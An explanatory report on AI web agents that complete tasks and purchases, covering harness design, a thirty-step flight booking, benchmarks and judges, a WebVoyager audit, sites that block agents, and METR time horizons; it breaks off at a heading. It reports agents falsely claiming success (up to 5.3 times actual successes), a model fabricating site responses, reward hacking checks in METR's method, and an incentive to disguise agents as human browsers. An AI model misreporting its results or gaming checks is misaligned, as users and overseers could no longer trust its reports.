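# AI agents that complete tasks across websites: how reliable they are, how long a task they can finish, and when they should ask before buying

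## What a web agent is and how it buys something

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages, clicks, types and submits forms to reach a goal a person has set. The goal can be small, such as finding a clinic's opening hours, or it can involve several sites and end in a payment. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses each action based on the page that has loaded. Older shopping bots instead follow a script that a programmer wrote for one site, and they break when the site changes. OpenAI, Google and Meta all offer web agents, and since November 2026 some of OpenAI's customers have been able to let an agent pay with their card.

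### The loop

The model receives the person's goal and the current page, then picks one action. The browser carries out the action, and the model receives the resulting page. A step is one reading of the page and the action that follows. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the agent reaches its limit on steps or time.

The model controls the browser only through ordinary software, which engineers call the harness. The harness carries out the model's decisions on the page and reports the results back. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes in detail the harness of an agent of the same name, which came second in a 2026 contest on live websites where the tasks were to look up facts, not to buy anything. At each step, the harness sends the model the task, a list of permitted actions, a text record of the model's earlier reasoning and actions, the five latest screenshots and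 sometimes a one-sentence note on what the last action did. The model replies with a short piece of reasoning and a single action. On average, the model received about 10,600 tokens (word fragments, or their equivalent in image data) per step and produced 127. The input was so much larger mostly because the harness sends the screenshots again at every step.

Han divides this round trip into four stages. Failures at any of them can look like bad reasoning by the model, and often they are something else:

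- Parsing, where the harness turns the model's reply into an action. The model sometimes wrote out an entire imaginary session in one reply, website responses included, and once it submitted an answer at step 1 without having seen any data. The harness now keeps the first action and discards the rest.
- Execution, where the action happens on the page. The service running the model was shrinking each screenshot before the model saw it, so every click landed at three quarters of its intended coordinates. On 24 practice tasks, a version with the fix succeeded 20 times, against 8 before. That version had other changes in it too, though Han credits most of the gain to this one.
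- Feedback, where the harness reports what happened. It told the model that a click inside an embedded frame had changed nothing, when in fact the click had worked, and the model abandoned it. On a payment page the same error could lead an agent to press the button twice.
- Observation, where the model gets its next view. Some values on charts and maps appear only when the pointer rests on them, and the model missed these until Han gave it a hover action.

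Han used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in all four official entries, but the score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100. Some of that gain may be luck, since each score comes from a single run on live sites. Most of the first ten-point jump came from finishing more tasks before time ran out. Opus 4.6 is also no longer a leading model, and a few of the faults were peculiar to it. But the whole 26-point gain is unlikely to be noise, so it makes little sense to discuss a model's reliability on the web without considering its harness.

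Better information does not always help, either. On ten tasks where the agent was stuck repeating itself, Han added notes that the model's last action had changed nothing. The model's reasoning referred to the notes, but the model repeated the action and all ten tasks still failed. The final version relies on hard limits in the harness, including 80 steps and 30 minutes per task.

### Screenshots and page structure

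WebFovea gives its model a screenshot of the page, and the model answers with the coordinates of a point to click. Other agents read the page's underlying structure as text, which can be its code (HTML, or the browser's live version of it, the DOM) or its accessibility tree, a shorter description that browsers maintain for screen readers. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows a wiki's home page in all of these forms. In the code, a link is a tangle of tags and attributes. In the accessibility tree, it is one line with the number 11, the word "link", the label "RecentChanges" and a note that it is clickable, so an agent can ask for element 11 instead of giving coordinates. In the screenshot, it is a word near the top.

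An agent that works from screenshots can click in the wrong place, and it sees only what is on the screen. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that it may have to scroll and look again to find a button that a structure-reading agent already has in its text. Screenshots can also miss dropdown menus, which the browser often draws outside the page. *ScaleCUA* (2025) traces this to Selenium and Playwright, two common tools for automating browsers, whose screenshot functions leave those menus out. In one of Han's tasks, the model clicked the same dropdown nine times, then gave up. The problem matters for buying tickets because booking forms use dropdowns for titles, birth months and countries. Han added a separate action that sets the option directly, while *ScaleCUA* redraws the menu inside the page so that screenshots include it.

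Agents that read a page's structure avoid those problems but have others. On realistic sites, raw page code quickly becomes too long for a model, according to *Building Browser Agents* (2025). The accessibility tree is compact, but many developers don't do the extra work of labeling every button and field. Some pages draw their content on a canvas, an area that the site fills with pixels, and *Region4Web* (2026) notes that this gives an agent reading the structure much less information. An airline seat map could easily be drawn this way. Han also found sites that hide digits by using obscure characters in the code that only the site's own font displays as numbers. On one such site, the font disguised only 3.5% of a line, but that part contained the figure the task asked for. If a shop hid its prices this way, an agent reading only the code would see the obscure characters instead.

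Many designers therefore combine the two. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark (a standard test) for agents on computers, phones and the web, supports pictures, structure or both, and uses pictures for its main results because every application has them. There is little evidence so far that combining them helps with shopping, where the agent could check a price it saw against the price in the code. Han gave the model a tool for this kind of check and tried it on six tasks. The model used the tool in five, and it fixed none of them.

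### A flight in thirty steps

Suppose a person types, "Book me a nonstop flight from Boston to Seattle on Friday, March 12, under $400 with a checked bag." The agent might buy the ticket as follows, with prices invented for this example.

| Step | Site | Action | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Open the flight search site | Yes |
| 2 | Search | Switch from round trip to one way | Yes |
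| 3 | Search | Type "Boston" as the origin | Yes |
| 4 | Search | Pick the airport from the suggestions | Yes |
| 5 | Search | Type "Seattle" as the destination | Yes |
| 6 | Search | Pick the airport from the suggestions | Yes |
| 7 | Search | Set the date to March 12 | Yes |
| 8 | Search | Press "Search" | Yes |
| 9 | Search | Filter for nonstop flights | Yes |
| 10 | Search | Sort by price | Yes |
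| 11 | Search | Open the cheapest result, at $349 | Yes |
| 12 | Search | Follow the link to the airline | Yes |
| 13 | Airline | Close the cookie notice | Yes |
| 14 | Airline | Select the flight | Yes |
| 15 | Airline | Choose a fare type | Yes |
| 16 | Airline | Add one checked bag, at $40 | Yes |
| 17 | Airline | Open the price breakdown and compare $389 with the limit | Yes |
| 18 | Airline | Continue to the passenger form | Yes |
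| 19 | Airline | Type the passenger's name | Yes |
| 20 | Airline | Enter the date of birth | Yes |
| 21 | Airline | Type the email address and phone number | Yes |
| 22 | Airline | Submit the passenger form | No: the data has left |
| 23 | Airline | Decline a paid seat | Yes |
| 24 | Airline | Decline travel insurance | Yes |
| 25 | Payment | Choose to pay by card | Yes |
| 26 | Payment | Enter the card details | Yes, until step 29 |
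| 27 | Payment | Enter the billing address | Yes, until step 29 |
| 28 | Payment | Tick the box accepting the fare rules | Yes, until step 29 |
| 29 | Payment | Press "Pay" | No |
| 30 | Payment | Save the booking number and report to the person | Yes |

Almost all of this is harmless. If the agent stops at step 21 and closes the tab, the person has lost only a few minutes. Step 22 sends the passenger's details to the site, which can't be undone. That hardly matters with a real airline, since the person wanted the airline to have them, but on a counterfeit site it could be a large part of the damage.

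Step 29 pays for the ticket. The airline may refund it, but that requires a separate request under the airline's rules, and some fares are nonrefundable. Paying is the standard example of a consequential action, which is one with effects outside the browser that are hard or impossible to undo. Sending an email and deleting a file are other examples.

Earlier steps can also go wrong, but their mistakes cost nothing until the agent pays. If it sets the wrong date at step 7, a person can still correct it for free at step 28, before the agent buys the ticket at step 29. Similarly, a $369 fare can look fine on the search site but exceed the limit once the agent adds the bag. A person should therefore have the chance to check the order just before payment, when every choice is visible and any mistake can still be fixed for free.

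A real run could be shorter if the airline already has the passenger's details on file, or much longer if pop-ups, logins and sold-out fares get in the way. Thirty steps is not an extreme length for a task. When Han raised the limit from 40 steps to 80 on eight lookup tasks, the number solved rose to four from at most one, and two of those four needed more than 40 steps.

### Buying through a direct connection

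A purchase can also skip most of those steps. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting people buy products without leaving the chat window, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (2025). The chat service and the shop's computers exchange the item, price, address and payment as data, so no agent has to read a page or find a button. This works only with shops that have built a direct connection, while a browsing agent can in principle use any site that a person can. OpenAI soon moved away from this feature, called Instant Checkout, and by March 2026 had introduced a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

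Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has something in between. Southern (2026) reports in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* that an agent in the browser can now update a checkout and, after the buyer confirms, place the order. It does this through WebMCP, which lets a web page offer an agent named functions to call. The agent still visits the shop but no longer has to find the right button. If an airline did the same, steps 18 to 29 might shrink to three or four, but the payment would be just as hard to reverse.

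### The products, from Operator to late 2026

OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own browser, in January 2025. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* describes a trial that year on an errand much like the one above. Operator had to find direct flights for a family, avoiding budget airlines and dates that conflicted with the children's college calendars, which it had to look up itself. After several minutes, it was ready to book. The tester withheld the login and card details, so the trial provides evidence about Operator's browsing but little about how it handles payment. In July 2025, OpenAI folded Operator into a mode called ChatGPT agent.

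Its current successor for personal errands is dots, a line of always-on assistants that OpenAI launched for paying users in September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among the jobs a dot can do. OpenAI added payments on November 13, as announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The wallet is available to Pro subscribers in the United States, who must approve each purchase. The card network then issues a substitute card number, which works with shops' existing checkouts according to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). What a dot can buy therefore depends heavily on whether sites and fraud filters block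 it.

Google's agents work inside the Chrome browser. With permission, Gemini Spark can use a person's signed-in accounts and saved passwords for jobs such as narrowing down flights (Sood, 2026, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*). A related feature, auto browse, fills in forms and builds grocery orders, but users must approve sensitive actions (Kanchwala, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*). Meta's agent, Muse, is free. Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta will fund it by taking a cut of transactions (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026), which gives the company a financial interest in purchases going through. People already use both Muse and OpenAI's agent, dots, to buy things (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*).

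Some sellers block outside agents. Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), although in 2025 it was testing its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers. On November 11, 2026, United announced that it would block unauthorized third-party agents, both on its own site and through travel agencies (United, 2026). The airline cited the risks of unintended purchases and shared passwords, and added that a human must confirm at check-in that the bags contain nothing banned. The Boston errand therefore needs an airline that allows agents. The remaining questions are how often the agent gets all thirty steps right, and at which steps it should stop and ask.

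## How success on websites is measured, and what agents score

Browser Use, a web agent, scored about 90% on one test of live websites, according to its makers. It scored 30% on another test that covered more sites and used human judges. In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) cite these figures as an example of how much a narrow test can inflate a result. Both figures are success rates, the share of attempted tasks that end in the requested result. The choice of tasks, and how a person or program decides which attempts succeeded, can affect the rate as much as the agent itself.

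### Saved pages, copied sites and live sites

Some tests use saved pages. Mind2Web, for example, has 2,350 tasks from 137 websites. The agent looks at a stored page and picks the next action. It gets credit for matching a recorded sequence of actions, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ClawBench*. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but the agent never actually does the task. In the Boston flight task from the previous section, an agent that sorted by price before filtering for nonstop flights would lose marks if the recording had those steps in the opposite order, even though both orders work equally well.

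Other researchers build working copies of websites and run them on their own computers. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies that include a shop, a forum, a map and a wiki. Steel.dev's *WebArena* explains that every task has a controlled starting state, so agents tested months apart face the same conditions. Agents can also place orders without charging anyone. But Yuan and colleagues point out that the copies lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays of the real web. They had AI agents generate 1,260 tasks, each with a small website that includes these annoyances, and kept the 934 that passed an automated check that the task was solvable.

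Live tests run the agent on real sites. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon and Google Flights. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 sites, and WebRetriever has 1,550 tasks on 800 sites. These tests come closest to what a customer would see, but the sites keep changing. Nearly half of Mind2Web's original tasks went out of date within two years, according to Yuan and colleagues. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks have a fixed date, such as a request for a hotel in Bali from January 1 to January 4, 2024.

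Some sites also block agents. *Back to Basics* (2026) leaves out 107 WebVoyager tasks that were outdated or that no agent could complete from the researchers' network. Leaving them out raised one agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2%.

Purchases are especially hard to test on live sites because researchers can't let eight agents repeatedly order the same groceries. Most live tests therefore only ask the agent to look something up. Zhang and colleagues found a way around this for ClawBench, which has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites. A person first does the task and identifies the request the browser sends to place the order. When an agent attempts the task, software attached to the browser detects that request, saves its contents and blocks it. The shop never receives the order, but the researchers can see what the agent would have bought. The block worked in all 153 human trial runs. However,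 ClawBench leaves out tasks that require a phone code or an ID check, and payments that the software couldn't safely stop.

### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

On a copied site, a script can check whether the agent completed the task, for example by looking in a shop's records for the lamp it was told to order. The copied shop in *TimeWarp* issues a unique confirmation code once an order goes through, which the script can check. Scripts are fast and consistent, but they only check for what the programmer thought of. A script that checks for a ticket to Seattle could easily miss that the agent also bought travel insurance. Scripts can also be less accurate than a model, as *WAREX* (2025) reports for REAL, a test with 112 tasks on copies of sites such as Amazon and Uber.

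Researchers can't see the internal records of live sites such as Amazon, so tests on them usually need a judge. People are the usual standard, but they are slow and they disagree. If the task is to "search for the latest preprints about quantum computing", one judge may pass an agent that runs the search, while another expects it to name a paper. Written criteria help a lot. When Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited WebVoyager in *Emergence WebVoyager*, they gave explicit rules for each task to two reviewers, who agreed 95.9% of the time.

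A model judge is a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether it passed. In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of several model judges with those of people. On average, the worst combination of model and method agreed with people 55% of the time, while the best, their own NavEval, agreed 91% of the time. NavEval does better partly because it reads the requests that the browser sends to the site, which show the filters the agent applied. A final screenshot of a flight list might not show whether the agent had filtered for nonstop flights.

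The 55% agreement rate overstates how good the worst judge was. The agents failed most of these tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with people roughly 70% to 80% of the time. The worst judge agreed less often than that, so more than half of the runs it marked as successes must have been failures.

A lenient judge flatters weak agents the most. Suppose a judge passes every real success and also one failure in ten. An agent that really succeeds 20% of the time then scores 28%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 91%. Real judges often lean this way:

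- NavEval gave all six of the agents it judged a higher success rate than people did, by one to five points.
- On Online-Mind2Web, an agent running Claude 4.5 scored 55.0% with human judges and 59.3% with the test's model judge, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*.
- The model judge in *Back to Basics* accepted 17 of the 107 tasks that the researchers had left out. Most of those passes were probably mistakes.

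Two judges can also report similar success rates while disagreeing about which tasks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues' model judge gave GPT-5.4 a success rate of 6.5% on ClawBench, a human reviewer gave it 8.5%, and their verdicts matched on 85% of tasks. Over 153 tasks, those figures work out to 10 passes from the model, 13 from the human and 23 disagreements, so the two didn't agree on a single success. Agreement was much better for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the same arithmetic gives 47 shared successes, out of 51 passes from the model and 53 from the human.

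### The WebVoyager audit

For a time, WebVoyager was the test companies cited when they launched a web agent. Akkil and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Emergence AI, had two people review all 643 tasks. They found 11 kinds of problem, then wrote a corrected version with 535 tasks. The new version names the site the agent must use, sets dates relative to the day of the test, and replaces questions that hardly needed a browser.

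They then ran OpenAI's Operator on the new version, and it succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported for the original. Results varied by site, from 100% on Apple's to 35% on Booking.com. The score on Booking.com, a travel site, is the more worrying one for an errand like the Boston flight.

OpenAI's figure was hard to check because the company hadn't said which tasks it removed or how it judged the rest. It was not unusual in this. Akkil and colleagues collected the conditions behind other published WebVoyager scores, including these:

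| Agent | Tasks counted | Who judged | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | 73.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Automatic | 85.8% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Automatic, with failures rechecked by hand | 89% |
| Project Mariner | Not stated | Three people per task | 83.5% |
| Operator | Not stated | Not stated | 87% |

Nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributed to Operator's 18-point gap, but some of the contributions can be roughly estimated. Dropping tasks can change a score a lot, as the nine-point jump in *Back to Basics* shows. Evaluators can also abuse the choice of which tasks to drop, or at least make it too optimistically. Browser Use left out 55 tasks as "impossible", but Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult.

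Easy tasks also raised the original scores. About 15% of WebVoyager's questions had answers that a model might know already or could find with one search, such as the men's 100-meter world record. If Operator got all of these right but completed only about two thirds of the harder tasks that replaced them, that alone would lower its score by about five points. This figure is a guess because the audit doesn't give Operator's results on the old questions.

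The new version also requires the agent to stay on the named site. In the original, an agent stuck on Booking.com could use a search engine to find a hotel elsewhere, but that now counts as a failure. This is stricter than some people would want, but it is right for someone who has asked for a particular airline or has credit with a particular shop.

Other companies' testing choices could also raise their scores. Skyvern changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. Browser Use had people recheck the runs that its automatic judge had failed or couldn't decide, but not the ones it had passed, so rechecking could only raise the score. When a site showed a CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to keep bots out, some companies counted it as a failure, while Emergence let a person solve it and then continued the run.

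Emergence, which ran the audit, makes Agent-E, a competitor of Operator, and the audit used a different and somewhat harder test, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI misreported anything. But a separate source, Wizwand's *Browser Use on WebVoyager*, lists OpenAI's computer-use model at 70.9% in April 2026, much closer to the audit's figure than to OpenAI's. 70% is probably a better guide than 87% to what a user of Operator would have experienced.

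### The best scores in 2026

Scores have since risen quickly, though not on every test. The results in the table come from papers, two websites that track scores (Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena All tasks* and Steel.dev), and a page by the company Careerflow that shows the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard.

| Test | Tasks | Early result | Leading result in 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
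| WebArena | 812 | GPT-4, 14.4%; people, 78.2% | cotomi Act, 75.7% | Yuan and colleagues; Wizwand |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | SeeAct with GPT-4o, 30.7% | Handoff, 97.7% | Steel.dev; Careerflow |
| WebRetriever, hardest part | 100 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21% | Claude Opus 4.8, 47% | Dong and colleagues; Han |
| ClawBench | 153 | New in April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33.3% | Zhang and colleagues |

On WebArena, agents now score almost as high as the people in the original study. Steel.dev lists a different leader, WebTactix, at a similar 74.3%. The top score on REAL, the other set of copied sites, is also about 75%, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab. These are large gains, but matching people on WebArena doesn't mean that agents can browse as well as people do. People failed more than a fifth of its tasks, which suggests that some are unclear or faulty. Wizwand also labels the leading entries as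 having received hints.

Scores on Online-Mind2Web have risen even more. Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to show that agents were much weaker than their WebVoyager scores implied. Apart from Operator, many of the recent agents they tested did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Now at least three products score about 97%: Handoff, Yutori's Navigator and, according to Steel.dev, a paid version of Browser Use. Human judges scored Handoff and Navigator. Handoff leads Navigator by only about one task in 300, so the test can no longer rank the leaders.

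Other agents with good models have scored well below 97%. ACT-2, which runs on GPT-5.4, scored 57.3%, and only 35.1% on tasks that took people 11 steps or more. In Princeton's own tests, the best result for *SeeAct* was 42.3%, with GPT-5. The harness could explain part of the difference, given how much Han gained by fixing one. Developers may also have tuned their agents to these tasks, which have been public since 2025. It is hard to know how much of the 97% would carry over to sites outside the test. Princeton has paused adding new models to its *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard and is instead working on how to measure reliability, meaning how consistently an agent succeeds on repeated runs.

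In the hardest part of WebRetriever, an agent has to reach the right page on a live site and then extract an exact answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right page 43% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 34% of the time. When the answer also had to be right, their scores fell to 21% and 16%. A shopping agent that behaved like this would often reach the right page and then misread the price.

Agents also scored about eight points higher when given written instructions for a site, so part of the trouble is not knowing how an unfamiliar site works. Claude Opus 4.8 currently leads on this part with 47%. Han's agent scored 57 in the contest based on it, but on a different set of tasks. Some of the 100 public reference answers no longer matched the live sites by the time Han used them, so a few correct answers may be marked wrong.

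### Tasks that end in a purchase

ClawBench is the most relevant of the four tests to the Boston flight, because its tasks end in an order, a booking or a submitted form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 44% on everyday tasks but only 23% on travel tasks. Judging by the percentages, the travel category appears to have only 13 tasks, so 23% is about three successes. No model solved more than four travel tasks. Across all categories, 68 of the 153 tasks were not solved by any of the eight models.

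Those models are no longer the leading ones, so today's agents would probably do better. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* now has a second set of 130 tasks with stricter scoring. It first records whether the agent sent the right kind of final request, then uses a model judge to check whether the request's contents match what the person asked for. For a flight booking, this would distinguish an agent that never pressed "Pay" from one that paid for the wrong date.

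The distinction matters because in six of the eight models, failures clustered at the final confirmation, where the agent had everything ready but didn't submit it. GPT-5.4 quit early in 85 of its 153 runs. Zhang and colleagues treat this as hesitation and count it as a failure, since the person has already told the agent to complete the task. But most of the products in the previous section are designed to stop before paying so that the person can check the order. ClawBench's scores therefore combine an inability to fill in the forms, which is clearly bad, with a reluctance to submit them, which may not be.

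Results from *WebForge* also suggest that purchases are harder than lookups. On its 934 generated tasks, 14 combinations of model and page format averaged 48.3% on consumer transactions, tied for the lowest of seven categories, and 56.9% on finding information. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because each step of a purchase depends on earlier ones, so a wrong entry in the cart or the address form carries through to the end. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 58% on consumer transactions and 70% overall, while Gemini 3 Pro had a much smaller gap, at 72% and 76%.

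Tests built specifically for shopping mostly measure how well agents choose products. DeepShop gives agents complicated requests to complete on live shops, and ShoppingComp also uses real products from the open web. WebMall has agents search and compare offers across several shops with a fixed catalog. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies DeepShop as a browsing test because it doesn't require the multi-step form work that a checkout involves. A good DeepShop score would therefore be evidence that an agent can find the right product, but only weak evidence that it can complete the purchase.

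### Pages that change or misbehave

Most of these tests leave open why an agent failed on a particular page. Bai and colleagues looked into this by building ten websites with 149 tasks and then altering the sites in six ways. They measured how many checkpoints the agents reached, such as opening the right page or filling in a form correctly. These are the averages for eight models:

| Version of the site | Checkpoints reached |
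|---|---|
| Unaltered | About 54% |
| Clutter and decoys in the page's code | 50% |
| Clicks and typing that sometimes fail | 46% |
| Shifted, resized or rotated elements | 46% |
| Pop-ups | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double-click, and the page explains this | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double-click, with no explanation | 26% |

People reached every checkpoint on every version. They averaged 7 steps on the unaltered sites and never more than about 10 on the altered ones. The agents used far more steps and often repeated an action that had already failed.

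The double-click results are the most dramatic but probably the least relevant, since very few shops require a double-click. Pop-ups and clicks that don't register are common, and they lowered the agents' scores by 8 to 11 points. All the models in this study are from 2025, so the sizes of these drops may be out of date.

Agents also often reported success when they had failed, which is more troubling for purchases. This happened on the unaltered sites too, but in the worst case Bai and colleagues recorded, agents claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. If an agent wrongly reports that it has booked a flight, the person may not find out until the fare has gone up. A booking number or an email from the airline is therefore a much better check than asking the agent whether it succeeded.

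Redesigning a site can also make agents less reliable. *TimeWarp* tests agents on the same 231 goals across six versions of its sites, each in the style of a different era of the web. The changes affected agents that work from screenshots the most. Agents that read the page's structure handled them better, unless their developers had trained them on only one version. An agent that works well on a shop's site could therefore get worse when the shop moves its search box.

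### Sites that block agents or leave out the price

An agent may fail at a live shop through its own error, or because the shop blocked it or left out information it needed. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes by reversing the usual test, keeping the task and the method fixed and comparing shops.

They first checked whether an agent could access the sites at all, by visiting the home pages of 555 merchants with two programs that openly identified themselves as bots, a simple one and an automated browser. At 105 sites, or 19%, neither program could read the page. The share was 29% for retailers and 43% for travel sites, though only 35 travel sites were tested. A better model would not fix these failures for an agent that identifies itself in the same way.

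An agent working inside a person's own browser may be blocked less often. Three of the four large merchants that the researchers examined closely, an airline, a resort and a hotel, refused the self-identified bots at their offer pages. All three let in an ordinary browser that an AI assistant was operating with a person present. The two kinds of visit differed in other ways, so the bots' self-identification may not be why they were refused. Even so, the result gives developers a reason to hide that their agents are bots. In *Back to Basics*, for instance, the researchers' browser presents itself as an ordinary copy of Chrome, although they never tried to get past a bot check.

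Tests differ in how they handle sites that block agents. *Back to Basics* drops the affected tasks, Emergence has a person help with CAPTCHAs, and ClawBench generally counts the block as a failure. Each choice is defensible. A developer comparing two models may want to exclude blocked sites, but someone who needs a ticket would count a blocked agent as a failure.

Shops can also make an agent's work easier by supporting WebMCP, the system of named functions that Shopify has adopted. nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), a vendor's test with 49 tasks on eight sites, compared agents using WebMCP with agents using screenshots or page structure. The WebMCP agents succeeded in 97% of attempts, against 84% to 94% for the others. That is a fairly modest gain in reliability over the best alternative, but WebMCP was also at least three times cheaper.

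Even after an agent gets into a shop's site, the site may not have enough information for it to decide whether to buy. At the resort, the nightly rate included a mandatory charge, but the page had no information about tax, so an agent with a fixed budget couldn't tell whether the buyer could afford the stay. It could still reject the offer, because the resort's clearly stated cancellation rule didn't meet the buyer's conditions. At the airline, the total was clear, but two policy pages seemed to conflict on what a passenger would get back after canceling within 24 hours.

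De Valois-Franklin and colleagues applied a fixed set of rules to the offer and policy pages of 330 online stores. They could work out the full price, with tax and shipping, at only 18. At 178 stores they couldn't, usually because of tax, and at the rest the result was inconclusive. The true number is probably higher. An AI model that rechecked a sample of the verdicts on prices and terms agreed with only 62% of them, mostly because the rules had missed information that was on the page.

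The researchers also stopped before the cart, and many American shops calculate tax only after the buyer enters an address. An agent that continues to checkout will often see the total there, but a spending limit is hard to apply earlier, while the agent is still comparing offers.

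## How the time horizon of a model is measured

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which researchers expect the model to succeed with a given probability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon indicates how difficult a task the model can manage, which test scores alone don't show. If an agent scores 75% on one test and 33% on another, the second test may simply be harder.

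METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that longer tasks should be harder for agents because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single action. METR found that how long a task takes a human strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. In the announcement, METR also noted that models couldn't yet reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant, which is close to what people now want from web agents. But METR's own tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it is unclear whether the results carry over to errands on the web.

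### From timed people to a curve

METR first pays people to do the tasks. They are professionals in the relevant field with about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task gets about four human attempts. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For times of two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five.

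A model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times. Like a web agent, it works through a harness, and METR chooses one that suits the model by first testing it on a small set of practice tasks. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR also looks for reward hacking, where a model gets a passing mark without really doing the task. Human reviewers check the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the mark.

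Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. It uses a logistic curve, a standard S-shape that is close to 100% for very short tasks and falls toward zero for very long ones. Task length is on a logarithmic scale, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. Two numbers, h and β, determine the curve, and METR's program picks the pair that best fits the passes and failures. The horizon at success probability p is then

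horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At a 50% success rate, the part in the first brackets equals 1, so the horizon is h. The other number, β, describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80%, the part in the first brackets equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and half of it if β is 2. A model with a small β fails at some fairly short tasks but also solves some very long ones.

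Claude Opus 4.6, the model in Han's web agent, has a small β. A research note that METR published in March 2026 puts its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and the note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That makes β about 0.6, which gives these success rates:

| Time a skilled person needs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
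| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

These rates are for tasks like METR's, so the 93% does not predict an agent's success rate on a flight booking that takes a person ten minutes. The last row is an extrapolation, because none of the tasks used to fit this curve takes a person more than 30 hours.

Many of the tasks are variations on each other, and METR groups them into about 80 families. It gives each task in a large family less weight, so that 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, METR redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random many times and fits the curve again each time. If a model's horizon depends on a few tasks, the estimate varies a lot between draws and the interval is wide.

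### The task suites

The first suite had 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and longer ones include writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that only 14 of the tasks behind the original horizons took people more than eight hours, so models would clearly outgrow the suite soon.

METR released the second suite, version 1.1, in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The suite now has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, but this had only a small effect on the results.

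The new tasks had a larger effect. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, although neither model had changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the different tasks and to chance, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A horizon therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model, so comparing horizons from different suites is risky.

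Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR changed the tasks again in November 2026. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the earlier suites, and some are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

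The same article says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from clearly below it a year earlier. This seems inconsistent with the staff's verdict, unless a design can narrowly pass and still be of no use to METR. Results like these are hard to turn into a time horizon because an expert has to judge whether a proposed test is any good, whereas a program can check whether code works. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

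### Horizons from GPT-4 to the newest models

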